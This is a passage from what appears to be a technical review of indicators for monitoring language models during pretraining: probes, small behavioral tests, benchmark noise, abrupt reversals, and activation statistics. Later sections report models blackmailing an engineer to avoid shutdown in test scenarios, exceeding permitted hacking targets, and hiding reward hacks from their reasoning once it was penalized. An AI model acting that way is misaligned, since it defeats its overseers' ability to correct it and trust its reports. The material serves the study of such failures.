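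After rescaling, fragility showed one difference that accuracy did not. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text unrelated to morality. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% in all three cases, but the critical noise was 1.37 after the repeated statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 after the other texts. The evidence is thin, because the 95% interval for the difference between fables and repeated statements ran from 0.01 to 0.91.

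### Truth probes that keep improving

A harder dataset can keep a probe informative for much longer. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built pairs of short factual statements that differ only in the answer. For example, one pair states that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or the Marine Corps (false). Each false answer is true of someone else, so the words alone reveal little about which statement is true.

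They measured probe error as 1 minus AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so an error of 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. The table shows the error of linear probes trained on the last token's activations with a million labels.

| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
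| End of the first pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

By step 10,000, the 7B model had processed about 42 billion tokens, five times as many as OLMo 2 1B had processed when its moral-word probe saturated. The 7B model's truth error still fell by more than half after that step. The two results are compatible because models learn the word statistics that separate moral from neutral vocabulary early, but accumulate the knowledge of particular people and places needed to judge these statements throughout training. Wu and Wei could also measure smaller improvements because they tested each probe on 36,000 examples, while the moral-word dataset has 240 pairs in total.

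Existing safety datasets are more likely to saturate early. Wu and Wei tested a word-only classifier on 14 public safety datasets and got an AUROC of at least 0.70 on all of them. On half of them, a probe on all layers of the finished Qwen2.5-7B model reached at least 0.90 with 32 training labels. A team that uses such a dataset may see probe scores rise sharply early in training and then stay flat, regardless of what else the model is learning.

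The number of labels also affects the error. For the released Olmo 3 7B, the truth error was 0.21 with 1,000 labels and 0.11 with a million, so curves are comparable only if every checkpoint gets the same number. Plotting error on a logarithmic scale also helps, because a rise in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.98 looks like a plateau even though the error has fallen by 60%.

Wu and Wei probed only six first-stage checkpoints of the 7B model and five of the 32B model, too few to show whether any improvement was abrupt. The drop after the first stage is hard to interpret because the data mixture changed at the same time. In the 7B model, the entire drop had occurred by the end of midtraining.

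### Predicting benchmark results from activations

Probes can also be trained to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before it generates anything. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) did this for training checkpoints, using questions from six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. They sampled eight answers to each question and recorded the share that were correct. Then they trained a probe to predict that share from the activations on the question alone.

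Linear probes mostly failed to predict the model's success. On Olmo 3 7B at step 800,000, their average AUROC was 0.58, no better than a prediction based on the loss. They did reasonably well on a set of reasoning tasks (0.73) but fell below chance on competition mathematics (0.47). A small transformer that takes in the hidden states of every layer averaged 0.79. The model's activations therefore contain information about its likely success, but a linear probe doesn't extract it reliably.

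The small transformer also kept working on later checkpoints. When trained at step 200,000, it had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one, more than a million steps later. On Apertus 8B, the AUROC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.78 to 0.74 by the end of pretraining. Liu and colleagues used saved checkpoints, but they fitted each probe only on an earlier one, as they would in a live run.

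Some of this stability may come from the questions. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks questions within one checkpoint, and hard questions tend to stay hard. A probe that had only learned to recognize hard questions would therefore transfer well without detecting whether the model had improved.

A test with damaged weights supports this concern. Liu and colleagues added strong random noise to the step-800,000 weights, and the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe's predicted average fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, less than a third of the true drop, while its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.76. A team could still use such a probe to detect that something had gone badly wrong, but would need occasional full evaluations to know how badly. Training a second predictor on the question text alone would show how much the activations add.

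### Readable information and used information

A probe can extract a property from the activations even if the model never uses it. Ji and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict the nesting depth of brackets from the activations of an untrained Pythia-1B, with an R² of 0.864 (the share of the variance that the probe explains). Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Even attention with random weights mixes information from earlier tokens, which probably leaves a trace of that count in the activations.

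The distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket is harder to predict, because finding it requires matching the brackets. R² for this distance rose over training from 0.034 at initialization to 0.684. The distance probe is therefore a much better candidate indicator of bracket matching, even though the depth probe scores higher.

A probe can also read information from a model's activations long before the model shows the behavior that seems to need it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had changed. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe would have been nearly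 useless for estimating when the model became able to answer. The size of the gap also depends on which layer is altered. With a later layer altered, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for a similar gap in Pythia-1.4B. Their prompts assigned tasks to six entities, added filler text and asked for one entity's task. The model made 330 errors in 400 trials at step 1,000 and 272 at step 143,000. The probe identified the right answer in 75 of the early errors and 225 of the late ones. In 147 of those late errors, up from 64 early on, the model gave the right answer a probability below one in six, the chance level for six tasks.

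A model's output scores can contain enough information to identify the right answer even when the model chooses the wrong one. Suppose a model gives two options scores of 0 and −2 when the first is correct, and 0 and −1 when the second is correct. It always chooses the first option, but the second option's score shows which is correct. So when a probe finds the right answer and the model outputs a wrong one, the information wasn't necessarily lost before the output.

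To check for this, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the model's scores for the candidate answers. On late errors with new prompt wording, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, so there was no sign that the activations held information missing from the scores. The test is weak because neither decoder did clearly better than guessing among the six tasks in the prompt.

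### Controls worth running

Several controls take little extra work once the activations are saved:

- Run the probe on the untrained checkpoint, and again with shuffled labels. At step 0, Rubin and colleagues' probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels, so some of its later accuracy owed nothing to training.
- Probe the input layer as well. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that a probe could predict bracket depth in Python code with 85.9% accuracy from the input layer of a fine-tuned Pythia-160M. Most of the brackets were shallow, which made a high score easy, so the share of the most common label is another useful baseline.
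- Test on wording that the probe never saw in training. A word-only classifier should take the same test.
- Choose the layer on separate data. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their own earlier analyses because it had picked the best layer using test accuracy, which inflates the result.

Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) compares probes with interventions in two-layer transformers. Ji and colleagues cite it as evidence that networks can carry readable variables they don't use. They performed such an intervention themselves when they removed the open-bracket activity in Pythia-1B.

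Ravulapalli and Chadha instead pushed the activations from the model's wrong answer toward the probe's answer. This corrected 56 of 298 errors at step 8,000 and 174 of 271 at step 143,000, while random pushes of the same size corrected 12 and 21. Pushing toward the true answer corrected 239 errors at step 8,000, so the later layers could respond to such a push well before the probe was accurate enough to guide it. Pushing along these directions can change the model's answer, but the unmodified model may compute its answers in another way.

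## Small behavioral tests run on each checkpoint

A linear probe can find information that a model never uses, so a team also needs to measure what the model does. A behavioral snapshot is a small, fixed set of prompts, such as 200 statements to label true or false, that the team scores on every checkpoint. It needs only the current weights, so a team can run it during training. Most published evidence comes from tests run after training ended, but developers also describe tests they ran during training.

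### Testing a model that can't follow instructions

During pretraining, a model learns only to continue text. If the prompt is just a question, the model may continue with more questions instead of an answer. Researchers therefore use few-shot prompts, which show several solved examples before the new item. The examples don't change the model's weights, but they make it more likely to continue with an answer in the same format.

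An early checkpoint may write something that the scoring program can't read. Teams can avoid this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. To test whether the model can classify a film review, the team calculates how likely it is to continue with "positive" and with "negative", and counts the item as correct if the right word is more likely. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so teams often divide the log probability by the answer's length.

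Base models need more support on tasks with many steps. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, had base models fix software bugs by continuing the log of an agent's work. Each log began with a few steps from an instruction-tuned model, and the researchers checked that these steps did not reveal the solution. The base model then wrote the next thought and command, and a program ran the command and added its output to the log.

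One team tested nine checkpoints of its own model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 10.2% at the end of the second training stage to 27.3% at the end of the third. The third stage introduced both examples of agents' work and longer contexts, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The test also separated checkpoints whose scores on conventional benchmarks had barely changed, but it requires far more computation than running a few hundred short prompts.

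### Why probabilities give smoother curves than accuracy

Accuracy on one item can only be 0 or 1. Suppose an item has two options, and the right answer's log probability rises steadily from 2 nats below the wrong answer's to 2 nats above it. The probability of the right answer rises from 12% to 88%, but accuracy stays at 0 until the two answers are equally likely and then jumps to 1. If many items cross that point together, accuracy on the whole test jumps too.

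The effect is stronger when the model must produce an exact answer of several tokens. If each token of a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1%. At 0.7 per token it is 2.8%, and at 0.9 it is 35%. Over that range the loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.11 nats, so the loss shows progress while the exact-match score is still near zero.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared ordinary benchmark scores with the loss on the correct answer in bits per byte. For each benchmark they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the largest gap between the scores of any two models trained with similar amounts of computation, and the noise is the standard deviation over the last few checkpoints of a run. They divided both by the average score so that measures in different units could be compared. The table gives the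 ratio for 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 14.9 |

The gain is largest where small models rarely produce a correct answer. Olmo 3's evaluation suite uses bits per byte for the same reason. But the ratio measures how well a benchmark separates different models, while a team watching one run needs to separate its checkpoints. A model can also assign a higher probability to the right answer and still not choose it, so the team should log accuracy as well.

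### Sampling error and checkpoint noise

A small test has a large sampling error. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy on 200 yes-or-no items, the standard error is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 2.1 points.

Two checkpoints tested on different sets of 200 items would have a standard error of 5 points on the difference in their accuracy. Using the same items for both reduces this error, because only items whose result changes contribute to the difference. If 20 items go from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 5 points with a standard error of about 2.7 points.

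Scores also vary between neighboring checkpoints even when the model isn't improving. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. If the scores were roughly normal, their standard deviation was about 0.4 points. Scores on a 200-item test would probably vary more, since each item that changes between right and wrong moves the score by half a point. If this variation had a standard deviation of 1 point and were independent of the 3.5-point sampling error, the total error of a single score would be √(3.5² + 1²), or about 3.7 points.

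A team can estimate this noise from the final checkpoints of one run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these models also varied more across the final checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order).

Averaging scores over several checkpoints also made it easier to predict which of two partly trained models would finish ahead. Adding more test questions doesn't always help. A set of 16 subjects from MMLU had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full benchmark, partly because some of the other subjects contain many wrongly labeled questions. Averaging over checkpoints treats a sudden dip as noise, but some dips in Olmo 3 were much too large to be noise.

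### Sudden reversals in Olmo 3

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) describes tests in which a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. In one, the prompt shows 32 arithmetic problems whose answers are 1 through 32, in order. The next problem is 68 − 62. A model that does the arithmetic answers 6, while one that continues the sequence answers 33.

On this test, Olmo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and standard benchmark scores appeared steady throughout. Sampling error can't explain the drop, because the test has 494 items and a standard error of less than 2 points.

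The suite has six types of test:

| Test | Shortcut | What the right answer requires | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Calling a good review positive, as usual | Following examples that label good reviews negative | 8 datasets, most with 1,000 items |
| Repeated answers | Repeating the answer that all the examples share | Solving the new problem | 4 datasets of 1,000 |
| Successive answers | Continuing a sequence such as 1, 2, 3 | Solving the new problem | 4 datasets of 493 to 2,726 |
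| Surprising facts | Choosing what sounds true | Knowing what is true | 287 and 277 items |
| Trick questions | Giving the intuitive answer | Working the answer out | 3 templates, 200 versions of each |
| Hidden identity | Treating biographical facts as unrelated | Inferring who they describe and recalling other facts about that person | 6 people, 5 questions each |

All the tests except the last compare the probabilities of fixed answers. For the hidden-identity test, the researchers sampled 200 answers to each question. They averaged every result over four random seeds, which changed the solved examples in the prompts.

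Reversals appeared in all six types. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the 32B model correctly named Hitler about 90% of the time from a list of innocuous facts. On follow-up questions such as the name of his doctor, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The 7B model had fewer reversals on some tests because it almost always used the shortcut. When every example in a letter-counting test had the same answer, its accuracy stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. The 8B and 70B Apertus models also showed reversals.

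Fine-tuning results were just as unstable. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. The same training made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. The result of this kind of safety test on one checkpoint may therefore be a poor predictor of the result on the next.

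### Explanations that Wen and colleagues ruled out

All of these results are retrospective. The researchers used only checkpoints from the main pretraining stage, in which the training data was randomly shuffled, so a planned change of data can't explain the reversals. They also tested four other explanations.

The same models were stable on ten common datasets, including ordinary versions of the sentiment and topic tasks, so not every test fluctuates this much. Failures to answer in the expected format could also cause fluctuations, but not in tests that only compare probabilities.

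A third possibility was that accuracy had exaggerated a gradual change. The reversals remained when the researchers plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the shortcut. This measure can still exaggerate a change, since it moves from +0.76 to −0.76 when the log-odds between two options go from 2 to −2. Logging the log-odds as well would let a team see whether the preference was drifting before it reversed.

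Finally, the weights might have been jumping back and forth with each update. The researchers loaded the optimizer's saved state, trained a checkpoint for one more step and found almost no change in its answers, even with a very high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the reversals but didn't remove them. The one-step test rules out jumps at each update, but a slower drift is still possible because the checkpoints that scored 81% and 0% were about 20 billion tokens apart.

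Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for the shortcut and for the real task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one wins. They tested the role of data by continuing to train a 32B checkpoint on selected parts of the original data. Data that had favored either arithmetic or the sequence in the original run kept the model on that same behavior, while random data led to more reversals. This supports the claim about data, but they didn't ablate any circuits, so the reversals aren't yet confirmed as structural changes.

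### What the reversals mean for test spacing

The three readings imply that the arithmetic failure lasted less than about 40 billion tokens. A team testing every 100 billion tokens would have had at most a 40% chance of seeing it. If a test had caught it, the team might have concluded that the model had permanently lost the skill. Smoothing would also have hidden the failure, since four readings of 81% and one of 0% average 65%.

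To catch reversals like this one, a team would need to test at least every 20 billion tokens, or 250 times in a run of 5 trillion. That is feasible only for tests that take very little compute. When a test result changes sharply, the team can test the checkpoints on either side and run evaluations there that take more compute. Repeating the test on the same checkpoint would help less, because the large swings were between checkpoints.

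A checkpoint that fails one test may pass a similar one, so the choice of datasets also matters. On tests with flipped labels, scores on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, had a correlation of 0.43 across checkpoints. The correlation between sentiment and topic datasets was near zero. Agreement between datasets was higher in larger models. Paraphrased versions of the same dataset agreed closely, so a team learns more from 50 items in each of four different datasets than from 200 variations on one.

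A few checkpoints did consistently well or badly across the suite. Wen and colleagues chose one of each, at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, and gave both the same post-training. After post-training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on robustness to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

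The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens also did better on both measures than the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining. This is useful evidence that the small tests reflect something that survives post-training, because the researchers chose checkpoints using one set of tests and judged them on another. However, the evidence comes from a handful of checkpoints in one run, and the researchers chose among them after the run had finished.

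### A stable order with unpredictable timing

Even if single scores can reverse, models might still acquire skills in a known order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They tested it retrospectively on ten models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 projects, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The tests covered 53 simple skills, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 combinations of skills, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals.

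They scored about 20 checkpoints per model and recorded when each skill first passed 80% accuracy. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over the 45 pairs (range 0.64 to 0.93). Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that depend on knowledge, and finally the harder combinations. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined skill appeared no earlier than the skills it was built from. In three cases it appeared before both of them.

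The agreement depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. The correlations fell substantially when the threshold was instead a fraction of each model's own best score. A weak model that peaks at 10% accuracy reaches half of its best score at 5%, which is little evidence of when it learned the skill.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that the timing of new skills was much less regular. They used ten Pythia runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, the models had to complete the second copy of a repeated string of numbers. Models of the same size learned this at very different points in training, and some of the smallest never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

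The probability of the correct token also rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next, so the jumps were not an artifact of using accuracy as the metric. To see what had changed, the researchers imposed attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint on the checkpoint before it. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered much of the missing performance, which is good evidence that the jump in behavior marked a structural change.

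Skills can appear in a fairly stable order even when it is hard to predict when each will appear. Suppose copying appears somewhere between 2 and 10 billion tokens, depending on the seed, and multistep arithmetic between 200 and 600 billion. Each skill's timing varies several-fold, but copying always comes first. Skills closer in difficulty can switch places without lowering the rank correlation much. With five skills, swapping two separate pairs of neighbors still gives a correlation of 0.8.

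The two studies also measured different things. Liu, Sun and colleagues averaged over many items per skill, while Baherwani and colleagues mostly followed single prompts and found that models could succeed on different prompts for the same task at different times. Seed-to-seed differences may also be smaller in larger models, which learned the tasks more reliably.

For monitoring, the order in which skills appear is useful mainly for noticing that a skill is late compared with others that usually appear around the same time. It can't give a specific point in training at which a missing skill should raise an alarm. Liu, Sun and colleagues also predicted the accuracy curves of combined skills from the model's activations on related tasks, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. These predictions would be hard to use for forecasting, because the method takes activations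 only from prompts the model already answers correctly.

Baherwani and colleagues saved time by using binary search to find the first successful checkpoint. This works only if a model never loses a skill once it has learned it. They checked that this was true for their tasks, but the reversals in Olmo 3 show that it may not be true for others.

### What developers test during training

Some developers run behavioral tests during training to decide what to do next. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers used a quick "Atomic Capability Evaluation" suite for diagnostic feedback. They released the intermediate checkpoints and training logs, which outsiders can compare.

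Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities at several points in training. For Claude Opus 4.6, it evaluated multiple checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots had gone through broad safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions without harmlessness training, which are less likely to refuse and so show more clearly what the model can do.

Anthropic has also tested for misaligned behavior during training. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was its first to include a detailed alignment assessment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that this was also the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live assessment during training. The problems it revealed included greater susceptibility to jailbreaks and harmful system prompts, as well as agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions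 in a fictional dilemma, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

This result was obtained during training, and it shows that behavioral tests can find serious problems before training ends. But the tests can also miss such problems. After later cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behavior, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going beyond its permitted targets.

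### When training acts on the indicator

A developer that finds a problem will try to train it away, and the test may then stop measuring the problem. Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments in which Anthropic trained models on scenarios similar to its agentic misalignment tests. For Claude Sonnet 4, about 10,000 examples of good behavior reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

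Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, even though these looked little like the test. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misaligned behavior on the test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

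A test can lose value even if its items never enter the training data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* objects to running the same tests on many snapshots and adjusting training until most of them pass. This procedure guarantees that the released model passes, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is aligned. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test. If a team tests 20 such snapshots, with independent results, and releases one that passes, the chance that it releases a flawed model is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real snapshots of one run resemble each other, so the true figure would differ, but the team still needs some tests that it doesn't use to make training decisions.

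Google has published an example in which the indicator improved while the behavior got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to score well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came from it.

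Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. A team logging only the terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

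Google analyzed this run after it finished and compared it with a similar one in which the grader had no access to the reasoning. In the second run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first. Counting hack-related terms might have worked reasonably well as an indicator in the second run, but in the first, a team could have noticed the problem only by also checking the solutions.

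Google gives this case as a reason for not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it added a monitoring classifier to some of its reinforcement learning environments. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Such precautions can fail by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Before relying on an indicator, a team should therefore check whether any part of the reward depends on it, even indirectly.

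## Statistics of activations and weights that need no labels

Some indicators don't require anyone to choose a skill or concept in advance, as behavioral tests and linear probes do. A team can measure how the model's activations vary on ordinary text, or compute statistics from the weights and updates that training already produces. The Fisher trace is one of these indicators, and it uses the model's own predictions in place of labels. Like loss curves and LLC estimates, these indicators reveal little about what the model has learned. All the results below come from retrospective analyses of saved checkpoints.

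### Effective rank and spectral decay

An activation vector can have thousands of coordinates, but the vectors for different texts may vary along only a few directions. Effective rank estimates how many directions the model uses:

1. Run M texts through the model and keep the last layer's activation vector at the final token of each.
2. Subtract the average vector and compute the covariance matrix.
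3. Find its eigenvalues σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the variance along independent directions.
4. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get its share of the variance, pᵢ.

The version of effective rank called RankMe is then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A related measure, the participation ratio, is 1/Σpᵢ². The table gives both for activations with four directions.

| Shares of variance | RankMe | Participation ratio |
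|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Multiplying every activation by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged, so overall growth in activation size doesn't distort these measures, but growth along one direction does. If the variance of one of four equal directions becomes seven times as large, RankMe falls from 4 to 2.6, even if the model still uses the other three as before. The number of texts also limits these measures, because M texts give at most M − 1 nonzero eigenvalues.

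The spectral decay exponent α describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink, assuming that the i-th eigenvalue σᵢ is proportional to i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth. A larger α therefore goes with a lower effective rank. RankMe can't exceed the model's width, so it is hard to compare across models of different widths, while α doesn't have this limit.

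### Three phases in OLMo and Pythia

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked both measures through the pretraining of OLMo 2 and Pythia models, using 15,000 web texts. The loss fell steadily, but effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

| Phase | Effective rank | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | Text is repetitive and ignores the context |
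| "Entropy-seeking" | Rises two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly match short n-gram statistics |
| "Compression-seeking" | Falls | Most of the gain in factual question answering occurs |

The phases also appeared in intermediate layers and in Pythia models below 1 billion parameters. They can repeat, as in OLMo 2 7B, whose rank rose and fell again later in training.

The researchers measured the match with n-grams by comparing the model's probabilities with those of an n-gram model, which predicts from the longest preceding sequence found in the training data. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that sequence had five tokens or fewer in about 89% of cases. The match peaked late in the second phase, about when accuracy on TriviaQA began to rise sharply.

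The strongest numerical link is with SciQ, a multiple-choice science test. Across checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank was between −0.64 and −0.89 for five Pythia models and −0.62 for OLMo 2 1B. But SciQ accuracy improved in both the second and third phases, while effective rank rose in one and fell in the other, so a single negative correlation can't describe the whole run. The reported p-values correspond to only about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model, and neighboring checkpoints aren't independent. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

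In an ablation, removing the ten directions with the most variance barely changed Pythia-1B's SciQ accuracy (from 0.838 to 0.849). Keeping only those ten lowered it to 0.225, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four answers. The researchers conclude that the whole spectrum matters. The result also suggests that effective rank can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the task, since the largest directions strongly affect it.

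They also reproduced the three phases in a linear toy model with no attention heads. The final compression appeared only when some tokens were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. Real language models meet both conditions. A rise and fall in effective rank can therefore come from a model learning token frequencies, without an attention circuit forming.

Effective rank also changed during the post-training of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, rising during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, then falling during reinforcement learning. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. When effective rank falls, it might therefore be useful to check whether the model's answers are becoming less varied.

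### Comparing activations between checkpoints

A more direct approach is to run the same text through two checkpoints and compare the activations. If a and b are the two activation vectors, their cosine similarity is a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, computed this similarity for the middle layer of every pair of checkpoints, averaged over sentences that test subject–verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, the activations changed markedly between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, while accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90%. In the first-generation OLMo-1B, the activations changed in stages, at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. Accuracy then mostly leveled off, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion tokens.

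The researchers used these shifts, together with accuracy, to choose checkpoints for closer study. They fitted a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by several checkpoints, and estimated how much removing each feature would hurt the model's choice of verb. In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had 2% of its total importance across three checkpoints at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. This is better evidence of a structural change than similarity alone. But the researchers chose checkpoints where something had visibly changed, so the results don't show how many features appear and disappear while similarity is steady.

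During a run, a team could compare each new checkpoint's activations with those of earlier checkpoints. It should keep the spacing between compared checkpoints constant, because checkpoints further apart will usually differ more. It should also subtract the average activation before computing cosine similarity, because a large part shared by all the vectors can hide changes in the rest. Suppose every vector has a shared part of length 3 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends on the text. If training replaces the text-dependent part with an unrelated one, the cosine similarity is still 9/10. Rotating the activations, however, lowers the similarity even if the model's predictions stay the same.

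### Sharp changes seen in 19 checkpoints

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) make the clearest recent claim of an abrupt change. They ran 96 long documents through Pythia-1.4B at 19 checkpoints and measured the participation ratio of each document's token activations at each layer. At each layer they also measured the distance between the document's average activation and that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document.

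As a document passes through the layers, these two numbers trace a path. The paths settled in the same small region in eight fully trained models from five architecture families, but drifted away in most networks with random weights. Between steps 256 and 512 of Pythia-1.4B's training, the share of deep-layer measurements inside the region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. Over the same steps, each layer's tendency to continue the previous layer's movement fell abruptly to near zero.

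Pythia-1.4B was not among the eight models, so a team could define the region before its own run. But the untrained checkpoint at step 0 was also inside the region, so position alone isn't a sufficient indicator. The data also can't show how abrupt the jump was, because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 256 and 512. Song and colleagues interpret the change as a phase transition and compare it with the formation of induction heads. However, it occurred between about 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens, earlier than induction heads formed in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, and Song and colleagues don't identify a circuit that formed.

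*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measured how sharply the accuracy of linear probes rises from layer to layer. The probes need labels, but the index covers the same early period. In Pythia-410M, a changepoint algorithm found a shift at step 256, where the average index rose from 39.6 to 66.0. It found none in Pythia-1.4B, where Song and colleagues saw their jump. That model's index reached 291 between steps 256 and 1,000, probably because of poor curve fits, and was near zero by step 4,000.

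Rahbar also used 19 checkpoints per model, ten of them at or before step 256, so more than half the data came from the first 0.2% of training. Before collecting data, Rahbar predicted a jump around step 2,000, when induction heads form. The shift in the smaller model came much earlier and didn't confirm that prediction.

### Weight norms and gradient norms

The norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is easy to log but hard to interpret, because optimizers often include weight decay, which deliberately shrinks the weights. In AdamW, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηω at every step, where η is the learning rate and ω the decay strength. At η = 0.001 and ω = 0.5, a weight that receives no gradient loses 39% of its size in 1,000 steps. A falling norm may therefore reflect only weight decay. Some training methods remove this signal by holding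 the norm constant. *Summer-22B* (Ryu and Han, 2025) describes a video model whose optimizer does this throughout training.

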